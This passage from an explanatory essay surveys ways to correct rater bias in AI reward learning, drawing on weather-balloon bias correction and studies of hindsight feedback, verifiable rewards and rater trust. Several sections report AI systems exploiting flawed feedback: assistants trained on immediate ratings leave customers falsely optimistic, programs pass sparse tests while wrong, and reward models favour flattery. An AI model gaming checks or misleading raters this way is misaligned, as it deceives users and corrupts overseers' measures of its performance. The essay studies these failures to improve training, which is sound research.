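| Followed the link | 0 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The second version implies that watching a video is a sign of dissatisfaction. Milli and colleagues traced this error to people being more likely to click "See less often" after opening a notification, probably because they don't know what it contains until they open it. In the simplified calculation, suppose 6% of users who opened a notification clicked the button. A 10% click rate among dissatisfied users would mean that 60% of those who opened a notification were dissatisfied, but if opening raises that rate to 20%, only 30% were.

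Once the model allowed for this, the estimates looked sensible. They also differed between cases that a fixed weighting would have treated alike. A long session was strong evidence of value when the user had entered the app through the notification (0.91), and weaker evidence when the user was already in the app (0.64).

However, the main test of the model was whether its estimates looked sensible. Milli and colleagues chose not to judge it by engagement, because they distrusted that measure, and they did not compare its estimates with users' own accounts. They changed the model after it gave implausible answers, though a pattern in the data supported the change. People's expectations about which behaviours indicate value therefore served as a second, informal anchor.

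Choosing the button also took judgement. Milli and colleagues considered the "favourite" button, which seems just as explicit, but rejected it because people also use it to bookmark a post or end a conversation.

### Waiting to see what happens

A satellite cannot influence the balloon measurements used to check it. Most feedback on AI systems lacks this independence, because the rater reads the system's output before judging it. Real-world events come closer to being independent. *Future-as-Label* (2026) proposes using them as training labels because their outcomes don't depend on the model and don't need human annotation.

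The usual way to turn an event into a reward is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is:

```
q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
```

This is lowest when p = q, so a system can't improve its expected score by sounding more confident than it should.

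One outcome reveals little about whether a 70% forecast was right. Distinguishing a true rate of 70% from one of 60% would take the outcomes of about 80 comparable questions, and outcomes arrive slowly. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes them as noisy and delayed compared with the checks that developers use for mathematics and code.

Developers have dealt with the delay in two ways. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, used more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Their system could search the web, so they had to filter out everything published after each question's cut-off date. Otherwise training would have rewarded the system for finding the answer instead of forecasting it. Training improved calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, by 30 to 40% and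 reduced searches per question from 3.8 to 2.25. The trained system, a small open model, forecast better than all four frontier models in the comparison, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

*FutureWorld* (2026) waits for events to happen instead. It generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the system's forecasts and reasoning, and assigns rewards once the answers are known. This removes the risk of leaks, because nobody has published the answers when the system makes its forecasts.

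Outcomes of this kind can show whether a forecast was right, but not whether anyone is glad about what happened. Developers still have to ask people about that, though they can ask later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that much rater bias comes from asking too early. A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of the conversation has to predict how the purchase will turn out, using information the assistant has just supplied. Training on such ratings therefore rewards an assistant for making customers too optimistic. Customers who give their ratings after using the product can judge the purchase from experience.

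Exposing people to real consequences would be slow and sometimes unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After each conversation, a language model predicts what the customer would buy and whether the product would meet their needs. The rater sees these predicted outcomes before choosing between two conversations. In the training runs, the rater is also a language model.

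The argument works even if the simulation is inaccurate, but only if the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer. If the simulator uses the product data to determine whether a television has 8K resolution, the assistant gains nothing by claiming that it does. Errors in the simulator could still teach the assistant something false about products, but they wouldn't reward it for deceiving the customer.

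In one study, 200 participants had to buy a product that met a stated requirement, with help from a chatbot trained on either immediate or hindsight ratings. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding, then learned whether the product met the requirement and rated the chatbot again. A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

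| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots scored equally well on the ratings that developers normally collect. The later ratings show that those scores were about 1.1 points too high for the first chatbot and almost unbiased for the second. Among the candidates, this is the clearest example of a second source of feedback revealing an error that the first could not.

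It is also a favourable case, because participants had a single requirement, set by the experimenters, which the outcome either met or didn't. Someone who takes an assistant's career advice may wait years for the consequences and never learn how the alternative would have turned out. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold in several stages. Even when people can see the consequences clearly and no longer have to predict them, they can still misjudge how good they are.

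### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can do without a human judgement of each answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this approach. The developer keeps the usual training method and replaces the reward model with a checking function:

```
reward(problem, answer) = α   if the check confirms the answer
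                          0   otherwise
```

The system produces several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the confirmed ones more likely while keeping the usual penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour. For a mathematics problem, the program may simply compare the final number with a stored solution. It may also check whether an answer followed a verifiable instruction.

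*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the main areas where such checks exist. Software can verify algebra, and proof checkers can verify formal mathematics and logic. Programmers can run code against tests. Databases contain the answers to some factual questions, and games have winners.

*Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) says the method's benefit is that it removes subjectivity and the cost of collecting preferences. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the method anchors the reward to ground truth, arguing that a model "cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker". It also warns that a model may learn solutions that pass the check but fail to generalise. A check is therefore an anchor for the task only if passing it means doing the task properly. The survey adds that the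 method cannot yet be applied to creative writing and open-ended conversation, because nobody has a reliable check for them.

Used in this way, a check replaces the raters on certain tasks and leaves their bias on all others untouched. A forecasting centre asks more of an anchor, since it uses balloons to correct satellites as well as to measure the air. A developer could use checks for that purpose too. Recall the raters who give extra credit b for a confident tone, so that their choices reveal only r + b. Suppose the developer shows them pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one confident and one tentative, and a program confirms that both are correct. If correctness is all that matters, the two have the same r. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing the confident solution are then:

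```
log-odds = [r(A) + b(A)] − [r(B) + b(B)] = b(A) − b(B)
```

If raters choose the confident solution 73% of the time, the bias is about 1 in log-odds. The developer could then subtract 1 from the scores of confident answers elsewhere, if we also assume that raters reward confidence as much in essays as in algebra.

Developers have also begun to combine checks with judgement when scoring a single answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) scores each answer against a list of weighted criteria. A program checks the criteria for which it can extract the relevant content and compare it with a known target, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option or a specific time. A language model judges the rest, such as whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original. The verified criteria limit how far a biased judge can raise the total score, but they don't by themselves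 correct the judge's bias.

### The choices of people who know more

Economists usually infer what people want from what they buy, and this fails when people buy by mistake. Developers have the same problem with raters. One response in economics is to use well-informed consumers as a benchmark.

*Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) compared purchases of national-brand headache remedies with those of cheaper store brands containing the same active ingredient. The average consumer chose the national brand 26% of the time, and pharmacists chose it 9% of the time. If pharmacists differ from other shoppers only in what they know, the 17-point gap measures how often ignorance leads people to choose the brand. Chefs also bought fewer national brands of staples such as salt and sugar than similar people in other jobs. Across food and drink as a whole, however, lack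 of information explained much less of the premium paid for brands.

Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, took the idea a step further. They surveyed American households about their knowledge of nutrition and their self-control, and combined the answers with records of what the households bought. They then predicted how much each household would drink if it knew as much as a dietitian and had no problems of self-control:

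```
bias = actual consumption − predicted consumption with full knowledge and self-control
```

"Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax" estimated that the average household would consume 31 to 37% less in sugary drinks if it had a dietitian's knowledge of nutrition and no self-control problems. The paper used this estimate of bias to calculate a national tax of 1 to 2.1 cents per ounce, which would move purchases towards the level that people would choose without the bias.

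The counterpart in reward learning would be to find out how ratings change with expertise, then predict how an ordinary rater would judge with an expert's knowledge. The aim is to recover the ordinary rater's preferences without the mistakes. Gold labels from experts could instead reflect the experts' own preferences, and a doctor and a patient may want different things from an answer about treatment even when both understand it perfectly.

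The method depends on separating knowledge from taste. Both studies adjust for characteristics such as income and age, but people who become dietitians may have already liked sugary drinks less, and the calculation would then attribute part of that dislike to their knowledge. Someone must also decide which differences count as mistakes. Few people would defend paying more for the same drug because of its label. Self-control is more contentious because the survey had to rely on people saying that they drink more than they should. Armstrong and Mindermann's example of the smoker shows how much can depend on whether we believe such statements.

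| Candidate | What it measures | What a developer must assume | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe states | The reward of one state, observed from another | Reports in safe states are correct, or at most q states are corrupt and more than 2q report | Any state that people can describe or evaluate from elsewhere |
| Gold labels | The average error of cheap ratings, or of a training loss based on them | Gold labels are correct and come from the same population as the ratings, or the developer can adjust for the difference | Tasks that experts can judge, limited by cost |
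| "See less often" clicks | Which notifications users did not value | Nobody clicks on what they value, and the model of the other behaviours is right | Behaviour that one platform records |
| Resolved events | Whether a forecast was accurate | The answer has not leaked, and the question resolves correctly | Events with a clear result and a tolerable delay |
| Hindsight feedback | Satisfaction once the consequences are known | People see the consequences that matter and judge them well; any simulation is independent of the system's claims | Decisions with consequences that arrive soon or that a model can simulate |
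| Verifiable rewards | Whether an answer passes a check | Passing the check means doing the task properly | Mathematics, code, logic, games and some factual questions |
| Informed choices | What people would choose if they knew more | Informed and uninformed people have the same tastes after adjustment | Choices that both groups make, where knowledge is measurable |

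## The case that bias can be handled without an anchor

Each candidate anchor requires a developer to decide which feedback to trust, and some researchers try to avoid that decision. Some look for bias in how raters disagree, or run experiments to provoke it. Others model human error, or remove specific faults from a reward model once they can name them. Still others accept that the true reward will stay unknown and look for behaviour that is tolerable anyway. Each approach substitutes something else for the trusted measurements that forecasting centres get from balloons, and is only as reliable as that substitute.

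### Learning whom to trust from disagreement

If one rater regularly contradicts three others, a developer learns something about the raters without consulting an expert. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, turn this into a training method. They give each rater k a trust value α_k, which multiplies the difference in reward in the Bradley–Terry model:

```
P(rater k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_k (R(A) − R(B))))
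```

Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's. A rater with a trust value of 1 prefers A 73% of the time, a rater with a value of 0 chooses at random, and a rater with a value of −1 prefers A 27% of the time. Reversing the last rater's judgements gives as much information as the first rater's judgements, though many methods would filter them out. The method learns the reward and the trust values together, much as VarBC estimates the atmosphere and the bias coefficients together.

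Theorem 1 in the paper gives two conditions under which unlimited comparisons determine both. First, the compared pairs must connect all the items, so that a chain of comparisons leads from any item to any other. Second, shared pairs must connect the raters in the same way, and the two items in each shared pair must differ in reward. Any two solutions that fit the data equally well then differ only by two constants, a and b:

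```
R′ = aR + b        α′_k = α_k / a        with a ≠ 0
```

The proof starts from the fact that a rater's choices determine only the product of the rater's trust value and the reward difference. If the log-odds of choosing A over B are 2 for rater 1 and −1 for rater 2, then rater 2's trust value is −0.5 times rater 1's, whatever the reward is. Chaining these ratios through raters who judged the same pairs fixes all the trust values up to one common factor, a.

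The constant b has no effect on comparisons. Hosseini and colleagues fix the size of a by scaling the trust values so that the largest is 1 or −1, but this leaves the sign of a undetermined. The data in the example fit equally well whether A is better by 2, with rater 1 reliable and rater 2 misleading, or B is better by 2, with the raters' roles swapped. Armstrong and Mindermann used the same symmetry to reverse a person's wants and planner together. A system trained on the wrong version would seek the behaviour that people like least.

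More comparisons cannot settle the sign of the reward, so the method relies on a majority. Training starts with all raters at the same small positive trust value and a reward model that scores everything 0. The first step therefore treats all raters alike, and the larger side sets the sign. Raters who agree with that side gain trust, and those who consistently disagree end up with negative trust values. Everitt and colleagues' majority vote also requires most reports to be correct.

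Hosseini and colleagues tested this with simulated raters, so they knew the true reward. The table shows how often the learned ranking ran in the right direction in 200 runs.

| Raters | Reward model starts at 0 | Reward model starts with large random scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

They also tried every mix of reliable and reversed raters in a group of ten. The method found the correct ranking in about 99% of runs when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones, and in about half when the numbers were equal. When most raters were reversed, it generally learned the reverse ranking.

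The gain can be large when most raters are reliable. In one simulated robot-arm task with three reliable raters and one whose judgements were reversed, the trained robot succeeded about 85% of the time. A robot trained on the true reward reached 100%, and one trained with equal trust in all four raters almost never succeeded. The raters in these tasks judged separate sets of pairs, so Theorem 1 does not apply, and only the shared reward model connected their judgements.

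Few real raters reverse all their preferences. A more likely problem is a bias that most or all of them share. Suppose every rater gives extra credit b for a confident tone. The theorem still holds, but the reward it identifies is r + b. All the raters receive positive trust values, and the model fits their choices perfectly.

The method may even count the judgements of a rater who doesn't share the bias against the correct answer. Let A be a correct but tentative answer and B a wrong but confident one, with r(A) − r(B) = 1 and b(A) − b(B) = −2. Three biased raters have log-odds of −1 for A, and a careful fourth rater has log-odds of +1. If most pairs are like this one, the method ranks B above A and gives the careful rater a trust value of −1. It then reverses the careful rater's judgements, the only sound ones, and counts them as further support for the wrong answer. Hosseini and colleagues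 acknowledge that the method needs a reliable majority, and they leave settling the direction of the reward "through external anchors" to future work.

### Experimenting on the user

Biechy and colleagues proved that choices alone cannot reveal a fixed bias, but they also showed how an observer can expose confirmation bias by changing the results that users see.

In the protocol for their Theorem 5.2, the observer picks an option the user already has confidence in. The user has to take it m times in a row, and the observer makes it fail every time. The user then chooses freely, and the observer uses that one choice to test for bias. An unbiased user has learned to avoid the option, while a biased one has overlooked the failures and takes it again.

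Suppose the user's initial belief is equivalent to having seen five successes and one failure, so they expect the option to succeed 83% of the time. After 16 forced failures, their expectations are:

```
unbiased user:                                   5 / (6 + 16)        = 23%
biased user who registers them all as successes: (5 + 16) / (6 + 16) = 95%
```

By the theorem, if the user is confident enough at the start, some finite number of failures makes the test as accurate as the observer wants. The paper's formula gives 260 rounds for an error rate of 10%, but in simulations 16 rounds separated the two kinds of user about that accurately. A gentler version lets users choose freely throughout and makes the option fail only when they pick it. This version took 27 rounds, but unbiased users soon gave up on the option and had an average of 9.6 forced failures instead of 16.1.

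The simulated bias was extreme. In the main test, a user who expects 83% success notices only about one failure in 3,600. The test also worked on much weaker biases, up to about a hundred times beyond the theorem's limit. Past that point, 600 rounds were not enough.

Here, the observer uses an outcome it caused, and therefore knows, in place of an anchor. This helps only if the bias distorts how the user sees that kind of outcome. For example, a user with a fixed bias might miss a quarter of all successes but never mistake a failure for a success. This user would see forced failures exactly as an unbiased user does, so forcing failures wouldn't reveal the bias. Forced successes might reveal it, since the user would miss some of them, but the theorem doesn't cover that test. If the user sometimes mistakes failures for successes, forced failures produce a difference in behaviour, but Biechy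 and colleagues don't calculate how long it would take to detect.

They consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use, because users would become frustrated or leave. They also argue that observers should never fabricate outcomes, and that tests should happen only with consent and when little is at stake. Someone who sticks with an option after several failures may have good reasons. The method would also need adapting for most reward learning, because a rater who compares two essays doesn't receive a success or failure that anyone could manipulate.

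### Modelling human error

A developer who knew how people make mistakes could allow for them directly, as weak-constraint 4D-Var allows for the forecast model's errors. Any model of human error will be somewhat wrong, so whether this works depends largely on how much harm a small inaccuracy does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, gave an early answer for learning from demonstrations.

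Their Theorem 2 describes the worst case for problems with a continuous range of actions. Whatever the data and the assumed model of human behaviour, there could be a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, but for whom the squared error between the true and inferred rewards is more than half the largest possible.

This construction gives the person a quirk exactly where the data fall. Suppose a number θ between 0 and 1 describes what someone wants, and people with a high θ tend to pick high points on a scale from 0 to 1. An observer sees one choice, 0.9, and infers a high θ. But people with θ below 0.001 may be a billion times more likely than the observer's model predicts to pick a point in one tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is narrow enough, they still almost never do so, and their behaviour looks normal. Yet the choice of 0.9 is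 overwhelming evidence that θ is close to 0.

Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice. Their Theorem 3 excludes it by assuming that behaviour responds smoothly to reward. Roughly, if a higher reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, an even higher one never makes them more likely to choose it again. Under this assumption:

```
average squared error in the reward  ≤  (2/c) × average error of the human model
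```

Here c measures how sharply the data distinguish between rewards, and the model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Halving the model's error halves the upper limit on the squared reward error. The assumption does not always hold, and the paper includes a simple navigation problem that violates it.

The team tested the relationship in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. They set the reward to be inferred, which was either the value of reaching a goal or the position of the pad. They simulated players who were short-sighted or overconfident about their control, and recorded ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. The inferred reward generally became more accurate as the assumed model came closer to the players' real behaviour, and small modelling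 errors did not lead to terrible inferred rewards.

These results assume that a perfect model of the person would single out one reward, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. They suggest that a better error model is worth having, but provide no way to recognise one. In Lunar Lander, the experimenters could watch what people did when the pad was in a known place. To do the same for essays, a developer would need essays whose true quality was known.

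Psychology offers cases of this kind for some errors. In the Linda problem, people read about a politically active philosophy graduate and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which cannot be more probable than the first. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model to judge whether a rater's choice reflects such an error, and they reduce the influence of suspicious choices:

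```
β = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(t − D)))
```

In this formula, D is the estimated probability that a bias affected the choice, t is a threshold, and s controls how sharply β falls around t. In training, β multiplies the reward difference, as the trust value did above, but it applies to a single choice instead of a rater and is never negative. With t = 0.5 and s = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and a choice with D = 0.8 gets 0.047. If three raters give the biased answer and one gives the correct answer, the correct answer initially has more influence, 0.95 against a combined 0.14. The judge assesses the chosen answer as well as the question, so a statistician who gets the Linda problem right keeps almost full influence.

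Horter and colleagues knew the correct answers because they took them from two datasets. The smaller has 205 multiple-choice questions with correct answers. The larger has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases, and they treated the option with the lowest score on the dataset's own measure of bias as correct. They simulated raters who favoured the biased answer to different degrees. On the larger dataset, the language model they started from chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time, and the table shows its accuracy after training.

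| Biased labels for each correct one | Ordinary training | Training with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The benefit depended on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, the method raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four on which the judge did little better than chance, the gain was at most one point.

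The judge was also systematically wrong about some biases. The team used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find and reverse these errors, and used known answers to help choose t and s. The method therefore still relies on a small set of gold labels to correct the judge. Reducing β also works only if some raters chose correctly. If every rater makes the same mistake, all the labels are still wrong, however little influence each one has.

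Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model reinterprets people's stated preferences, but they defend the practice for errors that psychologists have studied for decades. That defence works well for the Linda problem, where the rules of probability settle the answer, but no comparable rule determines how much sympathy a response should offer.

### Removing biases that have a name

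A developer can also look for specific faults in a finished reward model and remove them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examines five features that reward models may overvalue: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite those versions without it, so that both versions were machine-written and differed mainly in that feature. For each feature, three people compared the two versions in each of 100 pairs, and the majority's choice counted as correct.

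Reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Their training data probably explains part of this. When only one of two answers in that data used a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The models seem to have turned mild tendencies like these into strong ones. On the test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

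To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added that feature to the rejected answer, and trained the models to keep preferring the other answer. The average rate of conflict fell to 32.5%, and scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. Conflict fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

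Reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but this counted as good calibration because people preferred it too. Training the models to score lists lower therefore made them look worse. Comparing reward models with a human majority can reveal biases that the models add to human judgement, but it treats the majority's own biases as correct, so it can't show whether people like lists more than they should.

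*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) uses RM-Bench, a benchmark with known correct answers, instead of a majority. RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with a wrong one and presents each in three styles, from short and plain to long and heavily formatted. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy set, and the wrong answer has it in the Hard set. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on both.

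Wang and colleagues estimate how giving each training pair more weight would change the model's errors on each set. They then solve for weights that should improve the Hard results while worsening the Easy ones, and retrain the reward model. The table shows the accuracy of a model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B.

| RM-Bench set | Original data | Reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: correct answer more elaborate | 87.6% | 73.6% |
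| Normal: same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard: wrong answer more elaborate | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model relied much less on style. But it did not get better at recognising correct answers. Its accuracy when styles matched fell slightly, and its overall accuracy stayed about the same. It also lost 1.4 points on a separate benchmark. A version with more detailed targets for each subject raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.7 points but lost 4.3 on the separate benchmark. Gold labels again take the place of the anchor, because somebody had to establish which answers were correct and decide that formatting was not part of their quality.

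Both methods require developers to know which faults to look for. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to propose features that might explain a reward model's scores, without a prepared list. They test each proposal by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one, then checking whether the scores change as predicted. They select features that seem unrelated to quality and train the reward model not to favour them. But they still treat the answer that people preferred as the better one, so a feature that misleads both people and the reward model could survive.

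### Choosing without knowing the reward

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask what to do when the data leave several rewards possible. They treat each piece of feedback as a constraint. If a person prefers trip A to trip B, for instance, the true reward must score A at least as highly as B. The rewards that satisfy all the constraints form the feasible set. Many existing methods pick one of these rewards more or less arbitrarily and treat it as true. Lazzati and Metelli instead make the choice with the smallest worst-case loss:

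```
choice = the x that minimises  [ the largest loss(R, x) over every R in the feasible set ]
```

In their example, a simulated user called Alice values a ball at 0.7, a triangle at 0.2 and a square at 0.1. The task is to estimate how much more she would value always steering right on a certain road than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the feasible rewards allow any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The method calculates the 0.82 without knowing the true value, so a developer can see that the feedback is inadequate even to establish whether Alice prefers right or left.

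The same reasoning can sometimes settle a decision while the reward stays unknown. In Lang and colleagues' software assistant example, a successful installation is worth a with error messages on and b with them off, and the developer can learn from the ratings only that 0.9a + 0.1b = 5. Suppose the developer also knows that both values lie between −10 and 10. Then a must be between 4.4 and 6.7. If the only options are to leave the messages on or switch them off, the robust choice is to leave them on, because that loses at most 5.6 compared with the better option, while switching them off could lose 16.7.

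That conclusion depends on the assumed limits. If the developer knew instead that both values were between 0 and 10, either choice could lose up to 5.6, and the method would not favor either. Assumptions about which rewards are possible therefore provide some of the information that an anchor would.

The guarantee also requires the feasible set to contain the true reward, and biased feedback can exclude it. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a tentative correct one, their comparison rules out the true reward, and the real loss can exceed the calculated worst case. Lazzati and Metelli can allow for some error in demonstrations by assuming only that a demonstrator comes within a set tolerance of the best possible result. A developer could add a similar tolerance to comparisons, but would need to know how large the raters' bias might be, because the feasible set may still exclude the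 true reward if the tolerance is too small. A large enough tolerance lets in every reward, which leaves the developer in much the same position as Everitt and colleagues' household robot, which could do no better than split its time equally.

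## Whether the candidate anchors are unbiased, and stay so under training

Even the methods that avoid anchors need outside information about how wrong raters can be. The candidate anchors can supply it only if they are accurate enough themselves, though they don't have to be perfect, since the anchors used in weather forecasting aren't perfect either.

### How accurate a weather balloon is

Sunlight warms a radiosonde's temperature sensor above the temperature of the surrounding air. *Predictors and grouping for bias correction of radiosonde temperature observations* (Milan and Haimberger, 2015) reports that the bias depends mainly on the pressure, the height of the sun and the instrument. According to *Characterization of the long-term radiosonde temperature biases in the upper troposphere* (Ho, Peng and Vömel, 2017), manufacturers supply correction tables, but it is unclear when each country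 began to apply them and how much error they leave.

Ho and colleagues measured what remains by matching balloon readings with radio occultation profiles taken within two hours and 300 kilometres of them. This gave them more than 600,000 pairs from 2006 to 2014. The table shows the average daytime difference between the two at pressures from 200 to 20 hectopascals.

| Radiosonde type | Balloon minus occultation, in degrees |
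|---|---|
| Sippican | −0.06 |
| Shanghai | +0.18 |
| Vaisala RS92 | +0.20 |
| Russian AVK-MRZ | +0.66 |
| VIZ-B2 | +0.71 |

At night, most radiosonde types read slightly cold instead. *On the Accuracy of Vaisala RS41 versus RS92 Upper-Air Temperature Observations* reports that the newer RS41 appears less sensitive than the RS92 to the height of the sun. But changing equipment can itself put a false jump into a station's record, as Bormann and colleagues show for Saigon.

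ECMWF corrects radiosonde temperatures before assimilation, which requires a reference. The University of Vienna's *RAOBCORE/RICH Version 1.5.1* (2015) describes two methods. RAOBCORE compares each station with the background forecasts of a reanalysis. Those forecasts may already contain biases from radiosondes and satellites, so the reference isn't independent of what it corrects. In an older reanalysis that Dee describes, the difference between background and radiosondes jumped by about 1 degree in the mid-1970s because of a wrong correction to a satellite, not a fault in the radiosondes. RICH compares each station with its neighbours, which works only where the network is dense enough.

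*Radiosonde bias adjustments for ERA5* (Haimberger, Hersbach and Milan, 2015) judged RAOBCORE too dependent on the background and proposed a version of RICH that also accounts for the height of the sun. The solar part still relies on the reanalysis. *Solar elevation dependent radiosonde temperature bias adjustments back to the 1940s* (Haimberger, 2016) argues that this is justified because a reanalysis has a more reliable seasonal cycle than some radiosonde types, especially where stations launch around dawn or dusk.

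Another option was to give radiosondes their own coefficients in VarBC, but Haimberger and colleagues noted that radiosondes would then no longer be anchors. Tavolato (2013), in *Impact of GPS-RO on the variational bias correction of radiosonde temperature measurements*, had proposed using radio occultation as the anchor instead. Sunlight doesn't affect radio occultation, and its basic measurement is a time delay traceable to atomic clocks. Turning delays into temperatures takes further assumptions, but Ho and colleagues report that processing centres' averages agree within about 0.1 degrees over most of the useful range.

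Tavolato began with wind direction, where a station with the wrong north alignment gives a constant error. In a ten-day trial, correcting the radiosondes changed little when occultation data were also assimilated. The correction had a visibly larger effect without those data, especially at high altitudes. The temperature correction was unfinished in 2013, and ten years later ECMWF still corrected radiosonde temperatures outside the main assimilation.

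Occultation also has an unexplained discrepancy, the 0.05% that made the Met Office's forecasts worse. Bowler and Lewis found that it varies with latitude and has opposite signs in the tropical and mid-latitude lower stratosphere, so a single constant can't fully account for it.

In weather forecasting, therefore, an "unbiased" anchor is one whose error is small compared with the error it is meant to correct. The anchor's error should also have causes that people understand and that don't affect the instrument being corrected. A balloon that reads 0.2 degrees warm is good enough to correct a satellite that reads 2 degrees warm, although with Eyre's weights it would leave the background about 0.14 degrees too warm. It is too inaccurate to find a satellite error of 0.1 degrees.

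### How often automatic checks are wrong

Verifiable rewards seem to be the strongest candidates by this standard, since an answer's tone doesn't affect a program that compares two numbers. But programs can still reject correct answers and accept wrong ones.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared two kinds of checker on 500 answers to mathematics problems. A rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 and wrongly accepted none. It rejected one answer, 0.028672, because the answer key gave the same number as a fraction, 448/15625. A language model acting as judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168, a third of the total.

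Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. In most of them, rule-based checkers erred mainly by rejecting correct answers, and model judges by accepting wrong ones. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes how to find faults without human judges, by rewriting a reference answer in a form that is certain to be equivalent and seeing whether the checker still accepts it. In an audit of this type that Gupta and Joshi summarise, four set-ups of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers, so the details of the software matter a great deal.

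If a developer knows the error rates, they can allow for them. Let p be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and n the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then:

```
true share correct = (share accepted − p) / (1 − n − p)
```

Suppose raters approve 80% of a set of solutions, of which 70% are correct. A checker that accepts no incorrect solutions (p = 0) and rejects 10% of correct ones (n = 0.1) accepts 63%. Judged against that figure, the raters look 17 points too generous when they are only 10 points too generous. The formula corrects the figure to 0.63/0.9 = 70%, provided that n is the same for these solutions as for the ones used to measure it.

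The rule-based checker, which errs by rejecting good solutions, is the better anchor for measuring how much raters favour a confident tone. A developer needs pairs of solutions that are both correct, and rejecting good ones merely leaves fewer pairs, though the remaining ones may be unusually tidy. Accepting bad solutions does more damage, because a rater who rightly marks down a confident mistake will then appear to be biased against confidence.

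Tests for computer programs often accept incorrect programs. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on programming tasks with about three tests each, then checked their programs against a larger suite of about 105 tests per task. In the main experiment, 2,821 programs earned a reward by passing the original tests but failed the larger suite. Zhang's audit confirmed that about 48% of these were wrong. For the rest, failing the larger suite was not good evidence of a mistake, so that suite needed checking too.

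Proof checkers are the closest to perfect, but Gupta and Joshi point out that a checker verifies only the formal statement it is given. Someone still has to make sure that this statement expresses the intended problem. In one system that translated answers into formal statements before proving them, 84.5% of the accepted answers were right.

### The benchmark that experts had already checked

SWE-bench Verified shows how errors can remain in a benchmark even after careful preparation. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects and uses hidden tests to check whether a model has fixed each one. OpenAI created it in 2024 after experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three people examining each independently. Developers then used it for more than a year as a standard measure of progress.

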